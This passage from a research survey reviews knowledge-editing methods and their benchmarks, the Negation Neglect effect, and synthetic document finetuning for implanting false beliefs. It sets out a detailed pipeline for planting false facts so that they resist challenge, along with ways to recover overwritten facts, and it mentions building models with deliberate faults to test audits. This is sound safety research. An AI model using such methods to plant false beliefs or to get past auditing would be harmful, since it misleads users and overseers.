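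The paper does not control for such a bias. One control would be to ask about the old answer too. A model that had accepted the edit would call the English statement true and the French one false, whereas a biased model would call both false. Measuring how often each model accepts unedited true statements would also help.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the bias matters. On Wiki-Counterfact, the editor MEMIT-LTI installed only 6.4% of its facts in Qwen2.5, yet the model judged 18.8% of the statements true, the highest share for any of the nine editors. On MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 judged 74.1% of the statements true after editing with EMMET, compared with 11.9% to 16.8% for the other editors, even though EMMET had installed only 38.2% of the facts. An edit that made the model say "True" more often would explain these results better than one that gave it a firmer grasp of the facts.

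The scoring rule also lowers the figures a little. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, since these needed no change, but kept those that went from true to false. Suppose a model judges 20 of 100 statements true before the edit. After the edit, it judges 15 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80 true. It now judges 55% of the statements true, but the score leaves out the 15 that stayed true, so it is 40 out of 85, or 47%.

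The training text of Hase and colleagues' small model included sentences of the form "A is true". Editing the model to give A a high probability did not make it give "A is true" a high probability, and the average error in the relationship between the two probabilities grew from 0.40 before the edit to 0.52 after it. The edit therefore widened the gap between producing a statement and rating it as true. However, the model was far smaller than Qwen2.5 or Llama-3 and had never learned to treat the two forms as equivalent.

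### Training on documents that deny a claim

Models can also miss negation when they learn from whole documents. In 2026, researchers described Negation Neglect, an effect in which models trained on documents that label a claim as false come to assert the claim. They made up six claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that treated each claim as true. Then they added several sentences before and after each document warning that its content was fabricated.

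They trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion weights, on these documents and tested each claim with 50 questions. The table shows the average share of answers that asserted the claim.

| Condition | Answers asserting the claim |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5% |
| Trained on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Trained on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

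The model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt, so it could evidently understand the warnings. But training on these documents had nearly the same effect as training on documents without warnings. Putting warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Naming the real winner as well reduced the figure to 39.9%.

Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", did work. The researchers tried this with two of the claims, and the share of answers asserting the claim was 0% for one and 7% for the other. Liu and colleagues found the opposite, as an edit with "is not English" usually made the model output "English".

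The claim that still got 7% may help to explain the difference. It concerned an invented man who, according to the documents, was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still filled a blank about his job with "dentist". When the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words about dentistry, the figure fell from 7% to 1.6%. Learning to predict "dentist" had apparently tied the word to the man's name. A locate-then-edit method trains on little besides predicting such a word, while documents also contain many other sentences that fit only with the denial.

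Another experiment shows that a model can learn the documents without believing the claim. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen3.5 model on both documents with repeated warnings that Mount Vesuvius had not really erupted in 2015 and answers that denied the eruption. This model denied the claim, yet it predicted new documents of the same kind as accurately as a model trained on the documents alone. When the researchers continued training without the denying answers, the model quickly began to assert the claim. They infer that training favours solutions in which the claim is true, but they don't know why.

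The wording of the warning may matter more than its length. *gabeorosan's shortform* describes small follow-up experiments in which models also mostly ignored a flat denial, but believed the claims significantly less when the document named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert who rejected them. The original researchers had found that documents merely labelled as fiction were no better than the others, so naming the author, rather than labelling the document as fiction, may have reduced belief.

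### Facts that should change with the edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, which tests ripple effects, the wanted changes that follow from an edit. It contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. Its six criteria cover facts up to two steps away from the edit. Four test wanted changes, and the other two, preservation and relation specificity, test for leakage.

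The table illustrates the criteria with Cohen and colleagues' example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The figures come from *SUIT* (2025), which reports the accuracy of two editors after 100 single edits to popular subjects.

| Criterion | What the model should say after the edit | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 21.0% | 18.8% |
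| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100.0% | 7.4% |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 59.7% | 22.0% |

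The zeros are consistent with how these editors work. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", so the model never computes the key under which the edit stored the new value, at least not at the usual place. MEMIT's 13.1% for aliases is harder to explain, because Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% in every setting they tried. The set-up may have lowered MEMIT's scores.

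Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model knew the underlying facts. Even so, the average accuracy of ROME, MEMIT and MEND was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better, scoring 29 points higher on average than ROME with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model. The model could therefore draw many inferences when it read the new fact that it could not draw when ROME had written the fact into its weights.

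In a sample of 200 cases where ROME's edits to LLaMA failed these tests, the model gave its original answer in 20.5%, a non-answer such as "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. Qin and colleagues also found over-editing. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, for example, the model named Syria when asked which language he speaks.

Newer scores are higher, partly because the test has become easier. In 2026, Huang and colleagues compared ten editors on 839 edits from RippleEdits. With Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit reached 60.5% on logical generalization and 43.2% on reasoning questions, while their own method, JNO, reached 72.1% and 58.2%. But they gave every editor the related facts to install along with the main edit. These scores therefore measure how well an editor installs a group of connected facts, and give little evidence of what the model infers from one of them.

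Studies also differ in which edits they count. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* followed the benchmark's rule and scored only successful edits, which left 18 to 99 of its 100 edits, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeds only on easy edits could look better at ripple effects than one that also succeeds on hard ones.

### Questions that need two or more facts

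In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit also changes the facts it implies, using questions that chain two to four facts. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall each fact on its own, and counted a chain as correct if the model correctly answered at least one of three phrasings of the question.

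Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these chained questions. After ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions. After MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% of the facts but answered only 7.0% of the questions. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised these scores to 19.9% for ROME and 11.8% for MEMIT, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. GPT-J failed most of these questions even before editing, but the edits removed most of the ability it had.

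The original dataset had a flaw that affects experiments with many edits at once. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in the commonly used set of 3,000 questions, edits for one question changed the correct answer to another in 998 cases. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024. The figures above come from editing the facts for one question at a time, so these conflicts can't have lowered them.

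He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, studied why edited models fail multi-hop questions. To say which country the world's tallest building is in, a model first identifies the Burj Khalifa in its earlier layers, then retrieves the country in later ones. If an edit to the building's country changes only an early layer, it takes effect before the model has identified the building. He, Chen and colleagues therefore used ROME to write the same fact into several layers of GPT-J. The table gives percentages, with specificity measured on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts.

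| Layers edited | Two-step questions, first fact edited | Two-step questions, second fact edited | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

The average over both kinds of question rose from 16.1% with one layer to 31.6% with six. He and colleagues attribute this to better generalization and to the extra chains of reasoning that the copies allow. But all the gain came from edits to the second fact, and for these the correct answer to the two-step question is the edit's new answer. For example, if an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that outputs "Spain" for any building gets the question right.

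The specificity score of 17.0% means the model preferred the new answer for most neighbouring subjects, so leakage could account for much of the gain. Edits to the first fact avoid this problem. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, the correct country for the tallest building is France, which the edit doesn't mention. On questions that follow from such edits, editing six layers did worse than editing one.

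### Why one edit often leaves its consequences open

All these benchmarks assume that someone can say what else should change after an edit. Hase and colleagues argue that an edit often doesn't determine this. Their argument starts from belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, and the edit doesn't determine which. Denials leave especially many possibilities open. For example, an edit saying that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English rules out only one language.

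The implications of a new fact also depend on the claims the model already holds, and editors usually supply the statement without a source, evidence or context. The implications of extreme edits are even harder to determine. If an edit states that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether this implies that the Apollo missions brought back cheese or that someone lied about the rocks.

RippleEdits contains a small example of the problem. Cohen and colleagues say that giving Prince a new sibling shouldn't change who his mother is. But a rule they give for generating test questions says that siblings have the same mother, so Prince would acquire Carminowe's mother. Either outcome is possible, and the two could also be half-brothers. The DiCaprio example doesn't have a certain answer either, since a Syrian citizen probably speaks Arabic but doesn't have to.

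This argument doesn't apply to every failure. Prince Roger Nelson and Prince are the same person under any edit, and if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. AlphaEdit's 21.0% on logical generalization may include some disputable questions, but they can't explain its score of zero on the Paisley Park type. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates all its questions from explicit rules, so readers can at least see which consequences it assumes.

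For consequences that are only probable, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They generated sentences from Wikidata facts in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation. An ideal reasoner, a Bayesian model with access to the same sentences, then computes

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all schools

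Suppose 80% of the graduates of one school are architects, and 10% of the graduates of a second school are. If an edit raises the probability that someone attended the second school to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 for the first, the probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.135.

Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million weights on these sentences and edited it by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the edited fact correctly every time but the new related answer only 1% of the time. Before the edits, it agreed with the ideal reasoner on 97% of the same questions. The average error in the related probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59, while facts about other people hardly changed. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

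## Tests against rival answers, contrary evidence and re-editing

Researchers often test an edited model with prompts that don't challenge the new answer. They have also challenged it by offering the old answer as an option, supplying passages that support the old answer, disputing the model's response, and editing the same fact again.

### Choosing between the old and the new answer

Gu and colleagues turned edits into multiple-choice questions, which they call Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Questions. Option A is the unedited model's answer, option B is the edit's new answer, and the model replies with a letter. A second version adds option C, "I am uncertain / not sure". They used 1,000 zsRE questions, with edits that correct the model's mistakes. For example, when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered "Aubert", and the edit replaces that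 with the correct answer, "John Russell Hind".

The table compares the choices with the average likelihood margin (the new answer's log-probability minus the old one's) and with how often the model wrote the new answer exactly.

| Editor | Margin | Wrote the new answer | Chose the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.40 | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 8.17 | 72.5% | 41.9% |
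| UltraEdit | 2.95 | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The three editors rank in the same order by margin as by how often the model chose the new answer. Three editors can be ranked in only six ways, though, so the match is weak evidence that the margin predicts the choice. A positive margin also doesn't ensure that the model will choose the new answer. After RLEdit's edits, the new answer was about 3,500 times as probable as the old one (geometric mean), yet the model chose it for fewer than half of the facts.

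Gu and colleagues call it surface compliance when a model writes the new answer but doesn't choose it. They interpret this as a sign that the edit has not replaced the old belief. The totals in the table imply that surface compliance affected at least 30.6% of the facts after RLEdit (72.5 − 41.9), at least 21.2% after UltraEdit, and at most 20.6% after AlphaEdit.

The unedited model's written answers also differ from its choices. When the researchers built the set, the model gave the old answer to every question, but it chose the new answer for a third of them. Recognizing a correct answer may be easier than recalling it, but that can't explain the RLEdit result, where the model wrote the correct answer and then failed to choose it.

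The location of the edits may matter, though Gu and colleagues didn't test this. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, where it can alter what the model retrieves about the subject. RLEdit and UltraEdit changed layers between 11 and 24, which may mainly affect how the model writes the answer.

### Two versions, two orders and several wordings

The table that gives the percentages for the choices doesn't show whether the model could answer "uncertain". When discussing a figure that includes uncertain replies, Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model, but both are above it in the table.

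The two statements are compatible if the table comes from the two-option version. But in the same table, irrelevant passages cut the unedited model's share from 33.7% to 17.6%, which is easier to explain if the model could also answer "uncertain". The number of options also affects how to interpret RLEdit's 41.9%. With two options, the model must have picked the old answer for nearly all the other facts, while with three, many of those replies could be "uncertain".

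Models can also favour an option because of its position. Gu and colleagues tested the unedited model for this with three wordings and both orders. With two options, the model chose the new answer in 40.7% of cases when that answer came first and 38.4% when it came second. With three options, the figures were 50.0% and 51.3%. Position therefore had little effect overall, since a model that always replied "A" would have scored 100% and 0%. They report no such check for the edited models, although an edit could have created a preference for one letter.

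The unedited model's share ranged from 33.7% to 51.3% across the set-ups. Adding "uncertain" as a third option raised it by about ten points, although an extra option should only take replies away from the other two. RLEdit's gain over the unedited model was 8.2 points and UltraEdit's was 3.6. Both are smaller than the variation between set-ups, so neither method clearly changed what the model chooses. AlphaEdit's gain of 45.7 points is too large for that variation to explain.

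### Passages for and against the edit

Gu and colleagues then put short passages before the question. Each of the 1,000 example sets contains four kinds:

- *Parametric evidence* supports the old answer. The unedited model wrote it from memory.
- *Golden evidence* supports the new answer. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote it.
- *Counter evidence* supports a third answer, for example that Karl Ludwig Harding discovered 14 Irene.
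- *Irrelevant evidence* concerns unrelated subjects.

A natural language inference model checked that each supporting passage implied its answer and that the irrelevant passages were unrelated to the question. The model was 98% accurate in a manual check of 100 samples.

The researchers kept a parametric passage only if the unedited model repeated its answer after reading it. They call such answers firm beliefs, but the test is weak because the passage usually states the answer. In the published example, the passage credits Aubert but describes 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years.

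The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model chose the new answer.

| Editor | No passage | Supports old answer | Supports new answer | Supports third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

Passages supporting the old or the new answer had a much larger effect than the edit did. Gu and colleagues conclude that editing makes models more sensitive to context, but the table offers little support for this in the case of RLEdit and UltraEdit. Passages for the old answer lowered RLEdit's share by 26 points and the unedited model's by 20, but RLEdit started higher and both ended at about 15%. AlphaEdit is different, since its share fell from the highest in the table to the lowest.

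The third answer, Harding, was not among the options. After reading the passage about Harding, a model could choose only Aubert, Hind or, in one version, "uncertain". "Uncertain" is a sensible reply when no option agrees with the passage, though Gu and colleagues describe the rise in such replies as cognitive deadlock.

Yielding to a passage may not be a fault, either. The prompt includes an instruction to use "the given information and your own knowledge", and systems that retrieve documents depend on models accepting new information over their stored knowledge. The unedited model also yielded to a passage when it replaced its own answer with the correct one. Yielding is harmful if the passage is less reliable than the edit, but these passages have no source or date that the model could use to judge their reliability.

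A better comparison would use facts that the model learned in ordinary training and chooses about as often as AlphaEdit's new answers. If the same kind of passage overturned the edited facts more easily, that would be evidence that the model holds them less firmly. Misleading context can also overturn facts learned in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues found that it changed many answers that Qwen3 had always given correctly.

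### Editing the same fact again

If an edit fully replaces a fact, a further edit should be able to restore it. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a test called Round-Edit, which *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) describes as changing an answer and then changing it back. The final model should match the original or do better. One measure of the remaining difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, between the probabilities of the relation's possible answers before the first edit and after the second. It can show, for instance, that restoring one correct answer has suppressed others.

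Gu and colleagues ran three rounds of 1,000 edits. The first installed the correct answers, the second replaced them with false ones, and the third installed the correct answers again. The table shows how often the model chose the current round's target when given no passage.

| Editor | First round (correct) | Second round (false) | Third round (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
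| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

The drop in the second round is hard to interpret because the target was now a false answer, and the paper doesn't report how often the unedited model would choose it. The first and third rounds have the same targets, and between them AlphaEdit lost 22.6 points, RLEdit 14.1 and UltraEdit 3.1, though UltraEdit had gained very little to begin with. Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to lasting residue from the conflicting edits.

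General damage from repeated editing could also have caused the loss. By the end, each model had received 3,000 edits, not far below the 4,000 at which Liu, Zhu and colleagues saw AlphaEdit collapse, and AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks fell as edits accumulated. A control that made 2,000 edits to *other* facts before installing the 1,000 correct answers could have separated the two causes. If the model then chose the correct answers about 57% of the time, general damage could explain the loss without any conflict between edits.

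Some of the third-round results for AlphaEdit don't look like a general loss of ability. With a supporting passage, the model chose the correct answer 96.0% of the time, slightly more than in the first round, so it could still read a passage and pick an option. With passages supporting a third answer, it chose the correct answer 60.8% of the time, up from 53.6% in the first round. It also chose the correct answer more often after irrelevant passages (64.6%) than after none (56.8%). For some facts, the new answer was evidently still available, but the model didn't choose it when given the question alone.

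AlphaEdit's formula could also leave a specific kind of residue. The method protects the keys of earlier edits, and when it edits the same fact again, the key it must change is also one it must protect. Suppose the first edit stored the value v₁ and the second should store v₂. If the protected keys carry over between rounds, and leaving out the method's other terms, the second edit looks for the shift x that minimizes

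‖x − (v₂ − v₁)‖² + ‖x‖²

The first term is zero when the new value is fully in place, and the second is zero when nothing changes. The minimum lies halfway, at x = (v₂ − v₁)/2. The third round has two earlier edits to protect, so the value moves only a third of the way from this midpoint back to v₁. It ends at (2v₁ + v₂)/3, so a third of the false answer's value would remain. Editing several layers should reduce this shortfall, since each layer's edit targets the gap left by the previous ones. ROME lacks the second term, so it would not leave this remainder.

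In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested re-editing with far fewer edits. They made 100 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, then used AlphaEdit again to change 50 of the facts back. They assumed that the original model was unavailable, so they built an approximate target by removing the strongest components of the edited matrices.

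Agreement with the original model's next-token predictions on the 50 facts rose from 5% to 40%, close to the 44% that the approximation reached. But the predictions for the other 50 edits stayed the same in only 46% of cases, compared with 79% on CounterFact. Re-editing some facts can therefore disrupt other edits even when there are few edits in total, which may also have contributed to the losses in Gu and colleagues' third round.

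*OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that stores the weight change from each edit and rolls it back before editing the same fact again, so the weights never contain more than one edit of that fact.

### Prompts that express doubt

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* introduced two prompts that dispute an edited fact. One says that the answer can't be right and asks the model to rethink. The other insists on the old answer, adds an apology as if the model had already agreed, and repeats the question. On CounterFact, after ROME edits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the new answer to 99.9% of plain prompts, but it gave the new answer to 16.9% of the doubting prompts and the old answer to 40.7%. After MEMIT edits, it gave the new answer to 24.2% of the doubting prompts and the old answer to 33.9%.

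In the same paper, GPT-4 played a user who asked about related facts. A model edited with MEMIT returned to its old answer in 38% of 50 conversations. One edit had made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model's answers became confused when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, scored the two doubting prompts separately on 120 CounterFact edits. The table gives the percentage of edits that survived. MEGA, their own method, leaves the weights unchanged. When a prompt resembles the edit, MEGA shifts the model's internal activations towards those that go with the new answer.

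| Method | GPT-2 XL, doubt only | GPT-2 XL, old answer asserted | Llama-2-7B, doubt only | Llama-2-7B, old answer asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36 | 7 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 25 | 3 | 12 | 54 |
| IKE | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| MEGA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

For edits made with ROME and MEMIT, asserting the old answer did more harm than expressing simple doubt in GPT-2 XL, but less in Llama-2. If the prompts measured how firmly a model holds a fact, the assertion should do more harm in both models because it is more forceful. The scores probably depend a good deal on how each model continues these particular texts.

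One reason is that both prompts quote the new answer before disputing it, so a model can pass by copying it. When Cao and colleagues steered only layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, one variant produced the new answer on 2.5% of plain prompts but on 84% of those that expressed doubt. These edits had hardly worked, so the high score can't mean that they resisted a challenge. MEGA's edits did work on plain prompts, but a method that pushes the model towards one answer whenever the subject comes up will also score well on prompts that express doubt.

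Changing an answer when a prompt casts doubt on it isn't always an error. The first prompt says that the correct answer "is something else", so a model that changes its answer is following the prompt. CounterFact's edits also replace true answers with false ones, so a model that returns to the old answer is correct.

### Recovering the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models return to the old answer when text about it comes before the question. After AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to every plain prompt in one of their test sets, but it returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases when the prompt began with a Wikipedia summary of that answer. The researchers had kept only cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so this rate doesn't apply to edits in general.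 The model may also have copied the old answer from the summary, so the test would be more informative if the prompt didn't contain that answer.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, avoid both problems. Their method, MEMENTO, learns a prefix of 16 input vectors that goes before any question, and it doesn't change the edited weights. They trained the prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so it couldn't contain the test answers. Across three models and five editors, the edited model's top prediction with this prefix matched the unedited model's for 80.1% of the test facts. With a prefix of ordinary text tokens, the figure was 49.0%.

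Besides undoing edits, the prefix raised unedited models' accuracy on factual prompts from 35.8% to 55.1%, perhaps by making them output an answer directly. It might also favour answers that are common for a relation, but always giving the most common answer scored only 22.0% on LAMA's Wikidata facts. Most of the recovered answers must therefore come from information still in the weights.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) changes the weights and reaches a similar conclusion, that locate-then-edit methods suppress the retrieval of old knowledge instead of modifying it. A single mask that switches off a small set of weights reversed over 70% of edits not used to find the mask.

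The edited matrix is the old matrix plus a change that acts strongly only on certain keys, so an input that produces a different key can still retrieve the old value. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues' prefix reduced the change's effect at the subject's last token by 64–87%. But the reduction was about as large for facts the prefix failed to recover, so weakening the edit isn't enough to bring the old answer back.

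## Tests of whether an implanted fact behaves like learned knowledge

Locate-then-edit methods leave much of the old fact in the weights, and a learned prefix can often bring it back. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of generated documents that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how closely facts implanted by different methods behave like facts learned in ordinary training. They call this property belief depth and divide it into three parts: use of the fact in related tasks, robustness to challenge, and internal representation. Here, saying that a model "believes" a claim means only that it behaves as if the claim were true.

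Alignment researchers implant beliefs in a model to see how it acts when, for example, it mistakes a test for real use. They also do this to build models with known faults that they can use to test auditing methods.

### From a claim to a training set

SDF starts from what Slocum and colleagues call a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. For example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment in August 2022 that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. In the universe context for the opposite claim, the amendment passed by 52% to 48% because of turnout in rural counties, and a six-week ban followed. Such detail partly answers Hase and colleagues' objection that an edit often doesn't determine what else should change. A description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, could state whether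 a year still has the same length.

The procedure then has four steps:

1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each kind.
2. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
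4. They train the model to predict all of this text except the tag, using LoRA.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents, or about 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 to generate. Models usually began to assert the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

The variety of the documents matters as well as their number. One experiment kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many distinct prompts were used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were just paraphrases of the universe context. Greater variety made little difference to how the models answered direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the claim in related tasks. Direct questions therefore can't show whether a model can apply a claim or only repeat it.

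### Four classes of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false facts and sorted them by how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
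| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. For the last class, the researchers picked surprising real events and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. The unedited model often favoured the false version already, because it was the more likely one in advance. (The published list describes at least one of these events, the June 2025 attack on Minnesota legislators, as it really happened, so it is unclear what the false version was.)

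They implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using a system prompt, SDF, or the locate-then-edit method AlphaEdit. For the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, they used the best of 20 that Claude had written.

The probability that the unedited model gave the false option in two-option questions predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an r² of nearly 0.6 on most tests. Part of this relationship is automatic, as it was for the edits that Ge and colleagues studied, because a claim the model already favours needs little training to score well. The model's rating of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a weaker predictor.

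### Use in related tasks

One of the egregious facts is that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested its use in three ways:

- *Downstream tasks* ask for a piece of work in which the fact matters, such as code for a smart oven.
- *Causal implications* ask about a consequence without mentioning the fact, for example what safety rules a commercial bakery needs.
- *Fermi estimates* ask for a rough calculation that the fact should affect, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens.

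Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. On the downstream tasks, models with a system prompt and models trained by SDF usually acted on the false claim, unless it was egregious. Both also used it when answering the more indirect questions. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't use the false claim.

In one published example, the implanted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices that follow Fibonacci ratios, and the Fermi question asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with finance. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited it but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't mention it. Each model's figure comes from a single answer, but the example shows that a model can mention a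 claim in a calculation without the claim visibly changing the result.

The judge's instructions make this more likely to affect the scores. For Fermi estimates, the judge counts an answer as belief in the false claim only if it contains specific false details. A model that had learned the claim and reasoned from it without stating such details would score lower than one that named the invented researchers. SDF trains the model on those names thousands of times, so the judge may recognize belief more easily in SDF models than in others.

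Dropping ambiguous answers can also inflate a score. If 30 of 100 answers fit the false claim, 10 fit the truth and 60 are ambiguous, the reported rate is 75%, although only 30% of the answers showed the belief. The judge had to mark doubtful answers as ambiguous in the downstream tasks, but had to treat silence about the false claim as a sign of the true belief in the causal questions, so rates on these two tests aren't comparable. On direct questions about events after the cutoff, the unedited model declined to answer half the time and the SDF model 20% of the time. The scores leave out these refusals too.

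### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit changes single triples, so Slocum and colleagues had to break up each universe context, which is a story. They used Claude to split it into one-sentence claims and to rewrite each claim as a subject with an old and a new object. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the missing context changes the key under which the edit stores the new value. Making many differently worded edits per claim didn't consistently improve the results.

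A story also requires many edits about the same subject. Duan and colleagues found that several locate-then-edit methods do much worse in that case, because the edits share one key and interfere with each other. The comparison therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a narrative, which is what Slocum and colleagues wanted to do. It is weaker evidence about edits to a single triple, although the choice tests by Gu and colleagues give separate reasons to doubt how deep those edits go.

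### Robustness to challenge

Slocum and colleagues then repeated their direct questions under pressure. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that asserted the implanted claim. In the last, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim in a four-turn debate.

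The warning reduced belief only slightly in the SDF models but greatly in the prompted models. In the debates, SDF models mostly kept to their claims and often tried to persuade the opponent, while prompted models often conceded. AlphaEdit's edits failed under pressure. SDF was weakest on egregious facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

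In the published debate about Kansas, Claude challenged the model fairly mildly. It argued that so narrow a victory couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, but it never told the model that the amendment had been defeated. Stating the truth with some authority worked much better, and the SDF models' belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account.

Slocum and colleagues also gave the unedited model search results that supported the false claim. For most classes, it adopted the claim about as often as the SDF models had given it up. This suggests that an authoritative document can override a fact from ordinary training about as easily as one from SDF, so the SDF models' drop isn't by itself a sign of shallow belief. The comparison is close to the control missing from Gu and colleagues' tests with supporting passages.

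The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, and had it critique its own answer for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their four ways of extending the reasoning consistently lowered belief, and the model changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. This could mean that the beliefs are firm, or that training rarely rewards a model for questioning what it takes to be true.

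SDF models might only be playing along with the claim. To check this, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly once told to scrutinize its answers. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it dropped the subtle and pre-cutoff claims much more often than the SDF models did. Pretending therefore doesn't explain the SDF models' behaviour on those two kinds of claim.

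### Truth probes

Behaviour can't show whether a model computes something different when it asserts an implanted claim. A truth probe looks for such a difference in the hidden state h. It is a simple classifier,

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training on labelled statements sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe can use only one direction in the space of hidden states.

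For the standard version, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They used the hidden state at the last token in layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. They then applied the probes to statements of the implanted claim and of the truth it replaced. They counted a success only when the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

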